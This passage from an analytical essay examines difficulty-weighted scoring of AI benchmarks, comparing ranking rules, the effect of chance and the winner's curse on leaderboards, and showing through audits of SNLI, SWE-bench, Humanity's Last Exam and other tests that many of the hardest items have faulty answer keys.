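The gain is small. Varshney and colleagues do not say whether 5.2% is a relative increase or a rise of 0.052 in tau, but elsewhere they describe a rise in tau from 0.35 to 0.43 as roughly 22.8%, which is relative. If the 5.2% is also relative and tau was 0.6 for plain accuracy, tau was about 0.63 for weighted accuracy. Twenty-seven models form 351 pairs, so weighting would have put five or six more pairs in the right order. If tau instead rose by 0.052, weighting would have put about nine more pairs in the right order.

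The paper gives no error bar for this result, but another of its experiments helps to judge the size of the improvement. When the researchers ranked the models on three-quarters of the SNLI items, tau with the full ranking was 0.97, so about five pairs of models had changed order. Leaving out a quarter of the items therefore changed the ranking about as much as weighting improved the prediction.

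A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report the value of μ or how the researchers chose it. Because μ = 0 is plain accuracy, anyone who tries several values, including 0, and keeps the one that best matches the new datasets can never do worse than accuracy on them, and will often do slightly better by luck. A fair test would choose μ using some datasets and then measure the gain on others. It is unclear whether the researchers did this, so the 5.2% might reflect real prediction or come partly from fitting μ to the new datasets.

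The 27 models are also less varied than they might appear. They come from nine models, some of them different sizes of the same design, each trained three times, on 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. In 243 of the 351 pairs, one model had more training data than the other. More data usually helps on both old and new datasets, so either score should rank many of those pairs correctly. The other 108 pairs, in which both models had the same amount of training data, are more informative, but the paper does not report them separately.

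HANS may have strongly influenced the average. It has three parts, one for each type of shortcut, and if the researchers averaged over these parts separately, three of the five comparisons came from HANS. Its results may also be noisy. A model that always relies on the shortcut scores about 50% on HANS, because the second sentence follows from the first in half the pairs. Varshney and colleagues warn that comparing models whose scores are all close to chance gives little insight.

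Still, there is a plausible reason for a gain on HANS. Many of SNLI's easy items have a cue that points to the right answer, while HANS consists largely of items where an obvious cue is unreliable, so giving SNLI's hard items more weight makes it more like HANS. That weighting would be useful to someone who expects a model to meet cases where its shortcuts fail, and the gain occurred even though many of the hardest SNLI items had wrong or ambiguous labels. But importance weighting would produce the same gain, so it is weak evidence that difficulty weights measure capability in general. The smaller gains on MNLI and DNLI would be better evidence if they had been reported with a margin of error.

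### Which model is best at each level

Varshney and colleagues also divided the items by difficulty and found that no single model was the most accurate at every level, so the choice of weights could change which model ranks first. But the finding is weak evidence that different models have different strengths, because with 27 models, several of them closely matched, luck alone would often change the leader from one level to the next.

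They advise picking the model that does best on hard items if the application will involve hard cases, and the one that does best on easy items if it won't. Separate scores for each difficulty level are enough to make this choice.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce the accuracy ranking from a small sample of items. They chose mostly items of moderate difficulty, which they expected to separate the models best. With 1% of the items, their method achieved an average tau of 0.43 with the full ranking, compared with 0.31 for random items. The weighting formula instead gives the most credit for the hardest items. However, the sample was meant to match a ranking on the same data, while the weights are meant to forecast results on new data.

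### Consistent rankings of grammar correctors

Two years earlier, Gotou, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Taking the Correction Difficulty into Account in Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation*, had weighted the errors that programs correct in learners' English. Each error's weight is 1 minus the share of programs that correct it. They wanted to encourage researchers to work on difficult errors, because standard scores reward programs for fixing common ones.

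One of the paper's examples is the sentence "He have an aple", which should read "He had an apple". One system writes the correct sentence and the other writes "He has an apple". The spelling error gets a weight of 0 because both systems fix it, and the verb error gets 0.5 because only one does.

The standard score in this field, F0.5, combines precision (the share of a system's changes that are right) with recall (the share of errors it fixes), and counts precision more heavily. Gotou and colleagues added their weights to both and compared four systems on six collections of learners' writing. The ranking by ordinary F0.5 varied greatly between collections, but the same system, a transformer, ranked first on all six by weighted F0.5.

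This consistency shows only that the weighted ranking on one collection predicts the winner of the weighted ranking on the next. The researchers did not compare the scores with human judgements of the corrected texts or with any other outside measure of quality. They also calculated the weights from the same four systems each time, so a system that corrects different errors from the other three will earn extra credit on every collection, whether or not it is the best.

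Consistency is not enough, because two weighted scores can each be fairly consistent and still rank different systems first. A second score, weighted accuracy, uses the same weights as the first but also gives credit for leaving correct words alone. It usually put an older, statistical system first because that system made few changes. Gotou and colleagues accepted that the better measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

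The weights had a modest effect on the ranking of eight systems on one collection. Moving from ordinary to weighted F0.5 swapped two pairs of adjacent systems and left the other 26 pairs in the same order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.86. The top system stayed first.

The researchers also worked out how far their weights could favour an unusual system. Suppose that nine identical systems each correct the same 1,170 of 2,600 errors, and a tenth corrects 130 others that the nine miss. Each of the 1,170 errors has a weight of 0.1, because nine of the ten systems correct it, for a total of 117. Each of the 130 has a weight of 0.9, which also gives a total of 117. The tenth system therefore has the same weighted recall as the others, although it corrects 5% of the errors and they each correct 45%. The researchers suggested changing the weight formula to make such ties harder to reach, but left finding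 the best settings to later work.

Rewarding a system for correcting errors that no other system can correct makes sense if the aim is to encourage new approaches. It looks like a poor way to predict which system will serve a learner best, because most of the learner's errors will probably be ones that the nine ordinary systems can fix.

### Judging difficulty from the text alone

Both ILDAE and the grammar weights require models to attempt the items first. A measure based only on an item's wording would take less compute and would not depend on a pool of models. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on mathematics, finance and engineering problems.

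The researchers used templates that keep a problem's logic the same while changing details such as names and numbers. One template asks how long it takes someone to peel and cook a given amount of food. For each of 300 templates, they generated 1,000 versions and recorded which ones a model got wrong. They calculated the area under the curve (AUC) for each measure of difficulty. This is the probability that a version the model got wrong has a higher difficulty score than a version it got right. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

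The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Basis of the difficulty score | Mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Distance of the question from ones the model solved | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Difference in wording between the answer and the model's correct answers | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Distance between the model's internal representations of the answer and of its correct answers | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

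Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. The perplexity of a question was close to chance at predicting which versions the model would get wrong, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54 across three Llama models. The distance measure in the second row did only slightly better. Like WOOD, it compares a new question with a set of reference questions.

These results are a reason for caution about deriving weights from surface features, but they do not rule it out. Mondorf and colleagues compared versions of the same problem, so they did not test whether perplexity differs between easy and hard problems. Perplexity may also matter more when it varies widely. In a separate regression on the engineering problems, an increase of one standard deviation in the question's perplexity was associated with 69% lower odds of a correct answer.

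The measures based on answers worked much better, but they are of little use for setting weights in advance because they require the model's answer and a set of correct answers to compare it with. An examiner who had both could mark the model's answer directly. Part of these measures' success is also to be expected, because a wrong solution will usually look different from a right one.

The researchers used the last measure to search for difficult versions of each mathematics problem. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on these versions than on the original problems, and 2.2% lower on random versions. A problem's difficulty can therefore depend on details that don't affect its logic, and a weight based on the kind of problem would not reflect that variation.

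### Forecasting from what each item demands

A reader can also judge a question's difficulty from its meaning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model use written scoring guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the ability to work out what other people believe. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The rated collection is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems' tendencies, describes these levels as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly.

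A profile of demands gives more information than a single difficulty score. In one of the paper's examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The system will probably fail because the item requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. Another system with the same average ability might succeed.

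The scales also separate kinds of difficulty that a single weight would mix. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an exercise of ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is much harder than one addition but needs no better grasp of arithmetic. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A difficulty weight would give extra credit for the longer exercise, although that exercise mainly tests whether the model can avoid slips.

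The researchers tested prediction by training a separate forecasting program for each of 15 language models. Each program used an item's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. The average AUC, which here is the probability that an item the model solved got a higher estimate than one it failed, was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same forecasts from the question text. Its average AUC was also 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones.

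These forecasts are good and suggest that item difficulty, when described in enough detail, helps predict results on new data. But they are forecasts for single items. Plain accuracy gives every item the same chance of success, so its AUC is always 0.5, and any useful information about the items will give a higher one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy can work to some extent for choosing between systems, which is what leaderboards are used for. They did not test whether demand levels rank models on a new benchmark better than accuracy does.

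The forecasts were also less reliable for the strongest models. On unseen benchmarks, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models trained to reason step by step, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since the best models still solved many level 5 items. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and newer models would probably solve even more of the items.

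Few studies have tested difficulty weights on current models. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most research uses item difficulty to improve training, and relatively few studies use it for evaluation. ILDAE's prediction test used small models from before the chatbot era. The closest modern comparison is Hofmann and colleagues' test of IRT scores, which weight items by discrimination rather than difficulty.

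Researchers could run a better test with data like ADeLe's. They could set the weights and their steepness on 19 of the 20 benchmarks, rank the models by accuracy and by weighted accuracy, and see which ranking better matches the results on the benchmark left out. Repeating this with each benchmark left out in turn would show whether any gain extends beyond the hardest ones. The test would need more models of similar strength, because ADeLe's 15 models range from 10% to 84% in accuracy, and almost any sensible score would put most of them in the same order.

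## Comparisons of ranking rules, and the part played by chance

The choice of ranking rule mainly affects models of similar strength, which are also the models most affected by chance. To judge a reordering, one needs to know how much the rules disagree when data are plentiful and how much a single rule's ranking changes from one run of the test to the next.

### Seventy-two rules on four mathematics contests

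To compare ranking rules and measure the effect of chance, Hariri and colleagues gave 20 reasoning models the problems from four olympiad-style contests with 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Every model attempted every problem 80 times, a total of 192,000 attempts. They then ranked the models by 72 rules, including accuracy, IRT models, chess-style ratings, a version of PageRank, and voting rules that treat each problem as a voter.

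| Contest | Average accuracy of the models | Average tau with the accuracy order | Lowest tau | Other rules with exactly the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0% | 0.94 | 0.68 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 0.93 | 0.77 | 19 |
| HMMT 2025 | 33.3% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 34 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 58.8% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 26 |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.94 means about six pairs changed order. With 80 attempts per problem, the choice of rule usually made little difference.

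This agreement is less impressive because many of the rules could hardly have disagreed with accuracy. Of the 19 that ranked models in the same order as accuracy on AIME 2025, 11 work from the rate at which one model beats another, counting a tie as half a win. When all models attempt the same problems, this rate is 50% plus half the difference in their accuracy. A model with 78% accuracy would beat one with 74% at a rate of 52%, whichever problems each had solved. These 11 rules therefore use no information beyond differences in accuracy. Two more of the 19 are versions of the Rasch model, which must rank models by their number of correct answers.

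Rules that use other information are a better test. The minimax voting rule, which ranks each model only by its worst head-to-head defeat, had the lowest tau on both AIME contests, and the three-parameter IRT model had the lowest on BrUMO. The IRT model's extra parameter allows for lucky guesses, but lucky guesses are rare on problems without answer options, so estimating that parameter may have added mostly noise.

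These results don't prove that those rules, or the difficulty-weighted ones, are wrong, because the reference order is itself the accuracy order, calculated from all 80 attempts. Hariri and colleagues chose it because it is stable and easy to interpret, and acknowledge that there is no universal standard for judging ranking rules. Their example of models P, Q and R showed that two rules can disagree however much data there is. A low tau means that a rule ranks models by something other than average accuracy, which is what advocates of difficulty weighting want.

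The researchers also point out that the accuracy order agreed best with all the other rules on two of the contests and almost best on the other two. That comparison adds little support, because it counts the near-copies of accuracy many times over.

### Inverse-difficulty weighting

One of the 72 rules weights each problem by the inverse of its success rate:

weight = 1 / share of all attempts that solved the problem

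The share of attempts that solved a problem is limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, so a problem that nobody solved gets a large but finite weight. The weights are then divided by their sum. A problem that 10% of attempts solved counts five times as much as one that 50% solved. Under the grammar weights of Gotou and colleagues, which are 1 minus the share, the harder problem would count less than twice as much. Inverse-difficulty weighting therefore distinguishes much more sharply among hard problems.

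Within those limits, every problem carries the same total credit, which its successful attempts share equally. A success on a problem that few others solve earns a lot of credit, whether it comes from skill or luck.

On HMMT, the hardest contest, this rule's ranking had a tau of 0.811 with the accuracy ranking, so about 18 of the 190 pairs of models changed order. Only one other rule agreed less with accuracy on that contest. On BrUMO, the tau was about 0.82. On both AIME contests, and on all 120 problems together, it was at least 0.85, so at most 14 pairs changed order.

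Running the test again can change the order as much as weighting does. On HMMT, the accuracy ranking from a single attempt per problem had an average tau of 0.790 with the ranking from all 80 attempts. About 20 pairs of models were therefore in a different order, slightly more than inverse-difficulty weighting reversed. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 77.2%, but its scores on single runs through the 30 problems ranged from 66.7% to 90%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 75.3% and ranged from 63.3% to 86.7%. A leaderboard that ran each model once could easily have put either of them ahead.

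Difficulty weighting was somewhat less stable than accuracy in these single runs. Across all 120 problems, the accuracy ranking from one attempt had an average tau of 0.865 with the accuracy ranking from all 80 attempts. Hariri and colleagues list only the rules with the highest and lowest agreement, and inverse-difficulty weighting is in neither group, so its tau with the same reference is between 0.807 and 0.860. Using accuracy as the reference is unfair to a rule with a different aim, so they also compared each rule's single-attempt ranking with its own ranking from all 80. By that measure, inverse-difficulty weighting scored between 0.807 and 0.862, and accuracy again scored 0.865. The difference could be negligible or as large as five or six pairs of models.

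Difficulty weighting should make rankings somewhat less stable, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. With 20 models and one attempt each, a problem that only one model solves counts about 20 times as much as one that they all solve, so a single lucky success can move a model up the ranking.

Stability alone does not make a rule good, however, since an alphabetical list of the models would be perfectly stable. The most stable rule on the combined problems was a version of Nanson's voting method, which repeatedly eliminates the models with below-average support. It had a tau of 0.892 with its own full ranking but only 0.807 with the accuracy order.

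### Why the top score is too high

Those repeated runs all used the same problems, but a different set would also have changed the scores. With 30 problems, the choice of problems alone can give a model's accuracy a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

Even if each model's score is right on average, the top score tends to be too high, because the leading model ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the questions happened to suit it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

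*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two simulated models that have a 50% and a 50.5% chance of solving any task. Over 3,000 simulated tests of 500 tasks each, the winner scored 51.5% on average, although its true success rate averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43.4% of the time. When the models' true success rates were 10 points apart, the expected overstatement of the winner's success rate was less than 0.01 points.

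Every task in this simulation is equally hard, yet the winner's accuracy score is 1.2 points too high. An inflated top score is therefore not in itself evidence that success on easy questions is masking failures on hard ones.

Weighting by difficulty would not remove this bias and could make it worse. On a test with 80 easy and 20 hard items, counting each hard item ten times makes chance errors about 1.6 times as large, and the overstatement of the winner's score among near-equal models grows in proportion. Choosing among results can also add to the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that privately tested 27 variants before releasing one on a leaderboard. Someone who tries several weighting schemes and publishes the most flattering one gains the same advantage.

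### Correcting the winner's score

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling the response table. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. In February 2026, its leaderboard listed 173 systems, most of which combined a language model with software that lets it work on code.

The method draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the systems' results on each task together. It ranks the systems on this draw and calculates how far the winner's score exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, it averages these differences and multiplies the result by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a small draw is noisier than the full test.

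Each resample is deliberately smaller than the full 500-task test. The observed gaps between nearly tied systems are partly luck, but resampling all 500 tasks would make them look real. Smaller samples are noisy enough to hide those gaps but not the large ones.

Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and a third scored 78.8%, having solved two fewer tasks than each leader. A correction of 0.9 points lowered the leaders' scores to 78.3%. In the resampling, the leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places, and the third system took 26.4%.

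The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues argue that developers who claim a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. This warning is useful, but the test is rough because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too, and the two errors partly cancel. Comparing the two systems directly on the same tasks would be more informative.

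To check the correction, the researchers repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the systems on one half and measured the winner's score on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew the true success rates, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single simulation (the root mean squared error) fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55. The method therefore removes most of the average bias, but it can't determine how lucky a particular winner was. It can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead.

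Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. The researchers estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to reduce it to half a point.

### Which models could be the best

If chance could have decided first place, a leaderboard can list a group of possible winners. For each system, Xu and colleagues calculate a range of ranks that includes its rank in at least 80% of the resamples. For both leaders on SWE-bench Verified, that range runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues then go down the list, adding systems to the leading tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. This tier contains 13 of the 173 systems.

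The number of systems in the first tier depends on the method's settings. It rises to 29 with ranges that cover 99% of the results. It falls to four if tasks from the same software project tend to favour the same systems, though the researchers treat this only as a stress test because there are only 12 projects. The method also doesn't guarantee that the first tier contains the best system.

A confidence set does offer such a guarantee, under the assumptions of the method used. *The Leaderboard Lottery* applies this approach to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task. If dozens of models are nearly equal, the best one will seldom come first.

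Their method, multiple comparisons with the best, compares each model with its rivals on the same prompts. It excludes a model only if a rival's lead is too large for chance to explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The remaining models form the confidence set, which should contain the true best model at least 95% of the time. On six tasks calibrated to the leaderboard, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models. A buyer could reasonably choose among the models in a set by price or speed.

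Some leaderboards are less uncertain. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applied a related method to Chatbot Arena, and the set of models that could plausibly be the best contained only one. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and the analysis used Bradley–Terry scores calculated from a large number of these votes. But a clear winner may lead only on a particular mix of questions. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects, and they argue that any claim about the top models must take this into account.

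### Testing whether a rank change is real

Weighting tasks by difficulty can easily reorder models whose scores are close. Suppose that two models take a test of 500 tasks and get the same result on 460 of them. The first solves 21 of the other 40 and the second solves the remaining 19, so the first leads by 0.4 percentage points. If three of those 40 tasks are hard and count double, and the second model solved all three, it moves ahead by 22 to 21. But if each hard task was equally likely to be solved by either model, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time, so the new order is weak evidence that the second model is better at hard tasks.

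A paired resampling test can check such a change. The tester draws items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original test, keeping both models' results on each item together, then calculates the gap between the models in accuracy and in weighted accuracy. The tester repeats this several thousand times. If the weights depend on which other items are in the test, as they do in EIP or when a metric sorts items into groups, the tester must recalculate them for each sample.

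Keeping the results together matters because models tend to fail the same tasks. If two models each score about 79% on 500 tasks and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.6 points. If they disagree on only 40 tasks, as in the example, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

The test should examine three quantities: the lead in accuracy, the lead in weighted accuracy, and the shift from one to the other. For models X and Y, with hard items counting double, they are:

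| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead in accuracy | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Y's lead in weighted accuracy | 3.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Shift in Y's favour | 7.3 points | 1.9 points |

Under the same assumptions as before, the shift has a much smaller standard error than either lead, because both scores use the same answers and much of the luck therefore cancels out.

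The shift is almost four times its standard error, so Y does lose less than X on hard items, though someone who looked only at the two leads might dismiss this difference as noise. But neither lead is larger than its own standard error, so the data do not show which model is ahead on either score, and the change in rank does not show that weighting found the better model. Showing that the two scores truly rank the models in opposite orders would require both leads to be too large for chance to explain.

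Testing only the pairs that changed places introduces another winner's curse, because some may have done so by luck. The 395 models in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) form 77,815 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair separately at the usual 5% level would wrongly declare about 3,900 differences real. One method in that paper avoids this. In each resample, it computes the ratio of every pair's average difference to its standard error and records the largest ratio. It then counts a difference as real only if its ratio exceeds a threshold set from these maximums. The same approach could test the shifts that difficulty weights produce.

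Resampling items accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. That chance is a serious problem for a contest with 30 problems and a much smaller one for EIP, whose ranking used 35,550 questions. If models give different answers on different attempts, the tester should resample the attempts as well. Retraining alone changed the order of the film-review classifiers, so a proper test would have to include several training runs of each kind of model.

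## Audits of the hardest questions

Tests for chance assume that the answer key is correct. When the key is wrong, correct answers count as failures and the question looks hard, so difficulty weights may give the most influence to the most flawed questions.

As models improve, questions with wrong official answers make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose that 3 of 100 questions are faulty in this way and that a model solves 90% of the other 97. It fails about 13 questions, and 24% of those are faulty. A later model that solves 99% of the sound questions fails only about 4, and three-quarters of those are faulty.

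### The hardest sentence pairs in SNLI

Varshney and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. They inspected 50 of the SNLI sentence pairs with the highest difficulty scores, meaning those where versions of RoBERTa gave the official answer the lowest probability, and 72% of them were mislabelled or ambiguous. In one pair, the first sentence, "Trucks racing", is officially labelled as implying that four trucks are racing in a relay, although it contains no number or mention of a relay.

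The 27 other models averaged 13.65% accuracy on the faulty items, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among SNLI's three labels, because they mostly agreed on an answer other than the official one. After a person repaired the items by changing the text or the label, average accuracy rose to 69.9%, close to the 77.58% the same models scored on items the researchers considered trivial. Many of the "hardest" items were therefore fairly easy questions with bad labels.

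The 72% comes from a sample of 50, so its standard error is about 6 points, and it describes only the very hardest items. Some of the other items were hard for people too, because they required common sense. The faulty share also varies by dataset. In the paper's table of examples, it is 50% for CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 36% for Winogrande, which asks who or what a sentence refers to.

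### How a wrong key passes into the score

Suppose that 8 of the 20 hard items that models X and Y took have wrong official answers. X was marked correct on 2 hard items, both sound. Y was marked correct on 10, of which 4 were sound and 6 were faulty items where Y gave the same wrong answer as the key. Suppose also that X's answers to 6 of the 8 faulty items were actually right, compared with 1 of Y's. X can do this well despite its weakness on hard items because, as in SNLI, a faulty item may be easy once its official answer is corrected.

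| Treatment of the 8 faulty items | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y | Weighted accuracy, X | Weighted accuracy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 78% | 74% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Removed | 84.8% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Corrected | 84% | 69% | 76.7% | 61.7% |

When hard items count double, Y leads by 3.3 points under the original answer key. Correcting the key puts X ahead by 15 points on both scores. The 8 faulty items make up 8% of the test, but 13.3% of the weight when hard items count double and 28.6% when they count tenfold.

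If both models had failed all 8 items, X would still have led, but by 10 points of accuracy instead of 15. A wrong key lowers the scores only of models that know the right answer, so it can change the order of closely matched models even if none of them gives the keyed answer. The distortion is larger when the weaker model gives that answer. A model that knows the right answer won't choose the wrongly keyed option, but one that guesses among four options will choose it a quarter of the time. A model can also match a wrong key because it has memorised the test.

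### Programming tasks that models kept failing

SWE-bench Verified grades code with automatic tests that the model cannot see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

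The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the code. In 26, they checked for features missing from the description, and the other 7 had miscellaneous problems. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description does not mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

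Those 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. For the same reason, the audit cannot show how much more common flaws are among hard tasks than among easy ones. Counting the 138 audited tasks double would raise the 82 flawed tasks' share of the total weight from 16.4% to 25.7%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Few models solve tasks like these, so a score that rewards rare successes would give the most credit for this kind of recall.

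The benchmark's makers had already cleaned it up once, having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks before settling on the 500. OpenAI's audit led it to recommend SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, of SWE-Bench Pro itself, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

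Models can pass some broken tasks. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, although at most 72.6% of its tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. They must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. These faults make a task look easier than it is, so an audit that examines only failures will miss many of them.

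### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 expert questions from many fields, meant to be as hard as possible. A question qualified only if a panel of leading models failed it, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Models will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong, so such questions pass this filter more easily than sound ones.

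Estimates of the error rate depend on the standard. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of questions overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% under a stricter standard that requires only one expert to disagree. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a separate check by the research organisation FutureHouse, which used human reviewers and AI analysis. It found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading.

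*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit and covers the whole exam. Outside experts checked every question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. The audit accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain because the experts could not settle whether the question and answer were right. In one revised question, about a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, the official answer put the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

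The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of errors that affect scores, because some questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which graders ignore. The models' results give a better estimate. Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 8 to 12 points on the exam as a whole. If the other questions' results stayed about the same, the changed questions make up about a quarter of the exam.

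| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

This audit, unlike OpenAI's first, allows a comparison between the faulty questions and the rest. Before the revision, every model scored far lower on the faulty questions than on the whole exam. Afterwards, every model scored higher on them than on the whole exam, by about 8 points on average. So the questions that looked hardest, which difficulty weighting would have counted more heavily, were on average easier than the others once corrected.

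The effect on rankings was smaller. Although a quarter of the questions had errors, all seven models in the comparison kept their order on the whole exam, except that the revision broke a tie for fourth place. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Its final lead of 2.3 points could be chance, since there are at most about 650 such questions, but its gain of 38 points, compared with 30 for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to attribute to chance. A score that gave the faulty questions more weight would have underrated GPT-5.2 more.

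Models were also used in the repairs, which may have inflated these gains. The experts could see earlier model answers when they revised a question. They made the final decision, but they may have favoured answers that several models shared.

Wrong answer keys also distort scores that depend on confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its results, fell from 63 to 28, which means that errors in the exam had caused much of its apparent overconfidence. A metric like WMProb, which can penalize confident mistakes most heavily, would have penalized some correct answers.

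### Easy questions with clean labels

Cleaning up the labels can also reveal model failures that errors in the test had hidden. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks that many people considered solved. They gave them to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key, removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

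The original tests contained many errors. In a set of simple arithmetic problems, one question begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2. The researchers sampled 300 questions from GSM8K, a test of primary-school word problems, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%. On most of the 15 benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

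Yet on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These were the leading models in January 2025, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

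Difficulty weighting would make such failures harder to see. Most models solve the easy items, so those get small weights, and a strong model that misses a few loses almost no points. For someone who needs a model to process thousands of simple insurance claims, those few misses could matter more than any success on an expert-level question. Vendrow and colleagues report the number of errors on each benchmark instead of one combined score, which keeps these failures visible.

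### Correct answers that the grader rejected

Even when a question and its official answer are both sound, the grading program can score responses incorrectly. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard included MATH-Hard, which consists of 1,324 competition problems from the highest of MATH's five difficulty levels. The grader searched for the words "Final answer is" followed by the answer in a fixed format. It gave no credit to many correct answers that models introduced differently, and it did not count 0.333333 as a match for 1/3.

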